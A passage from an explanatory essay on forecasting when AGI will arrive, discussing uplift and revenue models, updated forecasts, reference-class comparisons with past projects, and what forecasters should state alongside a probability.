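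A high uplift also doesn't show that the last human contribution will soon be unnecessary. If AI did 95% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, the uplift would be 20, but the company would still need its engineers. The full model assumes that AI will eventually be able to do every coding task, so the remaining 5% can delay full automation but not prevent it. Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, raised the possibility that AI's judgement and trustworthiness will improve more slowly than its technical skill and hold back the trend, as one poor worker can hold back a team's output in Kremer's model.

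The forecasters added a method based on revenue. They extrapolated the leading AI company's sales and guessed how high these would be when it had an automated coder. Kokotajlo found it striking that time horizons, uplift and revenue all gave him about the same date. He says he chose the inputs without first working out what dates they would give, but one person with one general view of AI chose all of them, so the agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent forecasts would be.

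Three months later the forecasters moved their dates again. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration, which would put the speed-up from AI five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. All the forecasters now expected a superhuman AI researcher, a harder goal than an automated coder, in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it a 50% chance before 2029.

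An estimate of the whole company's pace is better evidence about integration than another test score. But the lower end of METR's range would be much less surprising than the middle. The forecasters also published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors.

### Which past projects resemble AGI?

In the third method, a forecaster picks a reference class of similar past projects and looks at how long they took, rather than guessing at steps and gaps. Buehler's students might have predicted their thesis dates better this way, because theses are plentiful and much alike. The method is harder to apply to AGI, which nobody has built before.

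The table below applies three earlier cases to AGI, counting from when many of the parts worked. That point could be March 2023, when GPT-4 was released, or late 2026, so the table shows both.

| Comparison | Time taken | AGI, if the parts existed in March 2023 | AGI, if they existed only in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic cell: PURE (2001) to SpudCell (2026) | 25 years | 2048 | 2051 |
| Driverless car: mock-town race (2007) to public rides around Phoenix (2020) | 13 years | 2036 | 2039 |
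| AI benchmark: FrontierMath Tier 4, from about 5% to 97.6% | 14 months | 2024 | Early 2028 |

The choice of comparison changes the answer by more than 20 years. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen would object to both columns, since he doubts that researchers have the necessary parts yet. The end points also aren't equivalent. SpudCell still depends on ribosomes supplied from outside, the first driverless service covered part of one metropolitan area, and a mathematics test involves answering questions that people have already written.

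Events since 2023 count against both extremes. A forecast that applied the benchmark's 14 months to GPT-4 would have predicted AGI in 2024. If it had used the cell's 25 years instead, it would have predicted that AI's separate skills would do little useful work together before the 2040s. But Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, combines planning, writing and testing programs, and the AI Futures Project reports that Claude Code's annualised revenue passed $2.5 billion in early February 2026, nine months after its release. The 13 years from the comparison with cars is consistent with both outcomes, though a single case can't show that it is typical.

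Even a class of very similar cases can mislead. Epoch AI reports that some people overestimated the 2025 score on SWE-bench Verified by reasoning from other benchmarks. The best score was already 72%, and scores on such tests usually climb quickly from there, so they predicted close to 90%.

To justify comparing AGI with an earlier project, a forecaster should name the feature that made that project fast or slow and show that AGI shares it. FrontierMath scores could rise quickly because a computer can check the answers and developers can easily try again. Rare but dangerous failures held up driverless cars, and slow experiments held up the cell builders. Writing down the relevant features before looking up how long each project took helps keep the forecaster's preferred date from influencing her choice.

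By this standard, "AGI" often belongs in more than one class. An AI that improves programs inside a company gets feedback quickly and easily, much as it would on a benchmark. The robots that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders require are more like driverless cars. An AI that maintains itself and keeps improving without people is more like the cell, though software is far easier to copy. A forecaster can therefore use a different class for each step or gap, which gives her some evidence for numbers she would otherwise have to guess.

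### What to write down with the date

Suppose someone gives a 40% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI will carry out research projects alone, from choosing the question to writing the paper. Readers can't tell from the number how she has allowed for the work of combining separate abilities. She should say which abilities already exist, such as searching the literature, writing code and analysing data, and which of them have worked together and for how long. OpenAI says its agents can do some well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, but people still direct them.

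She also needs to list what the AI system gets from outside. People choose the question, divide it into tasks, often supply a way to score the result, and decide whether to believe it. SpudCell's makers helped readers judge their work by stating that the ribosomes came from *E. coli*, and a forecast about AI needs the same kind of statement. If an agent uses a scoring program 30 times an hour, that program belongs on the list, because the AI researcher in her forecast will have to work without it.

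Finally, she should say what result would change her mind and by how much. For example, she could propose giving agents 20 month-long projects twice, once with tests and detailed instructions and once with only a paragraph describing the aim. If the agents did nearly as well with only the paragraph, she might raise her estimate from 40% to 60%. If they finished most of the projects with the tests and instructions but almost none without them, she might lower it to 20%. Her present estimate has to equal the average of her possible later ones, weighted by their chances, so these figures are consistent only if she thinks the two results are equally likely.
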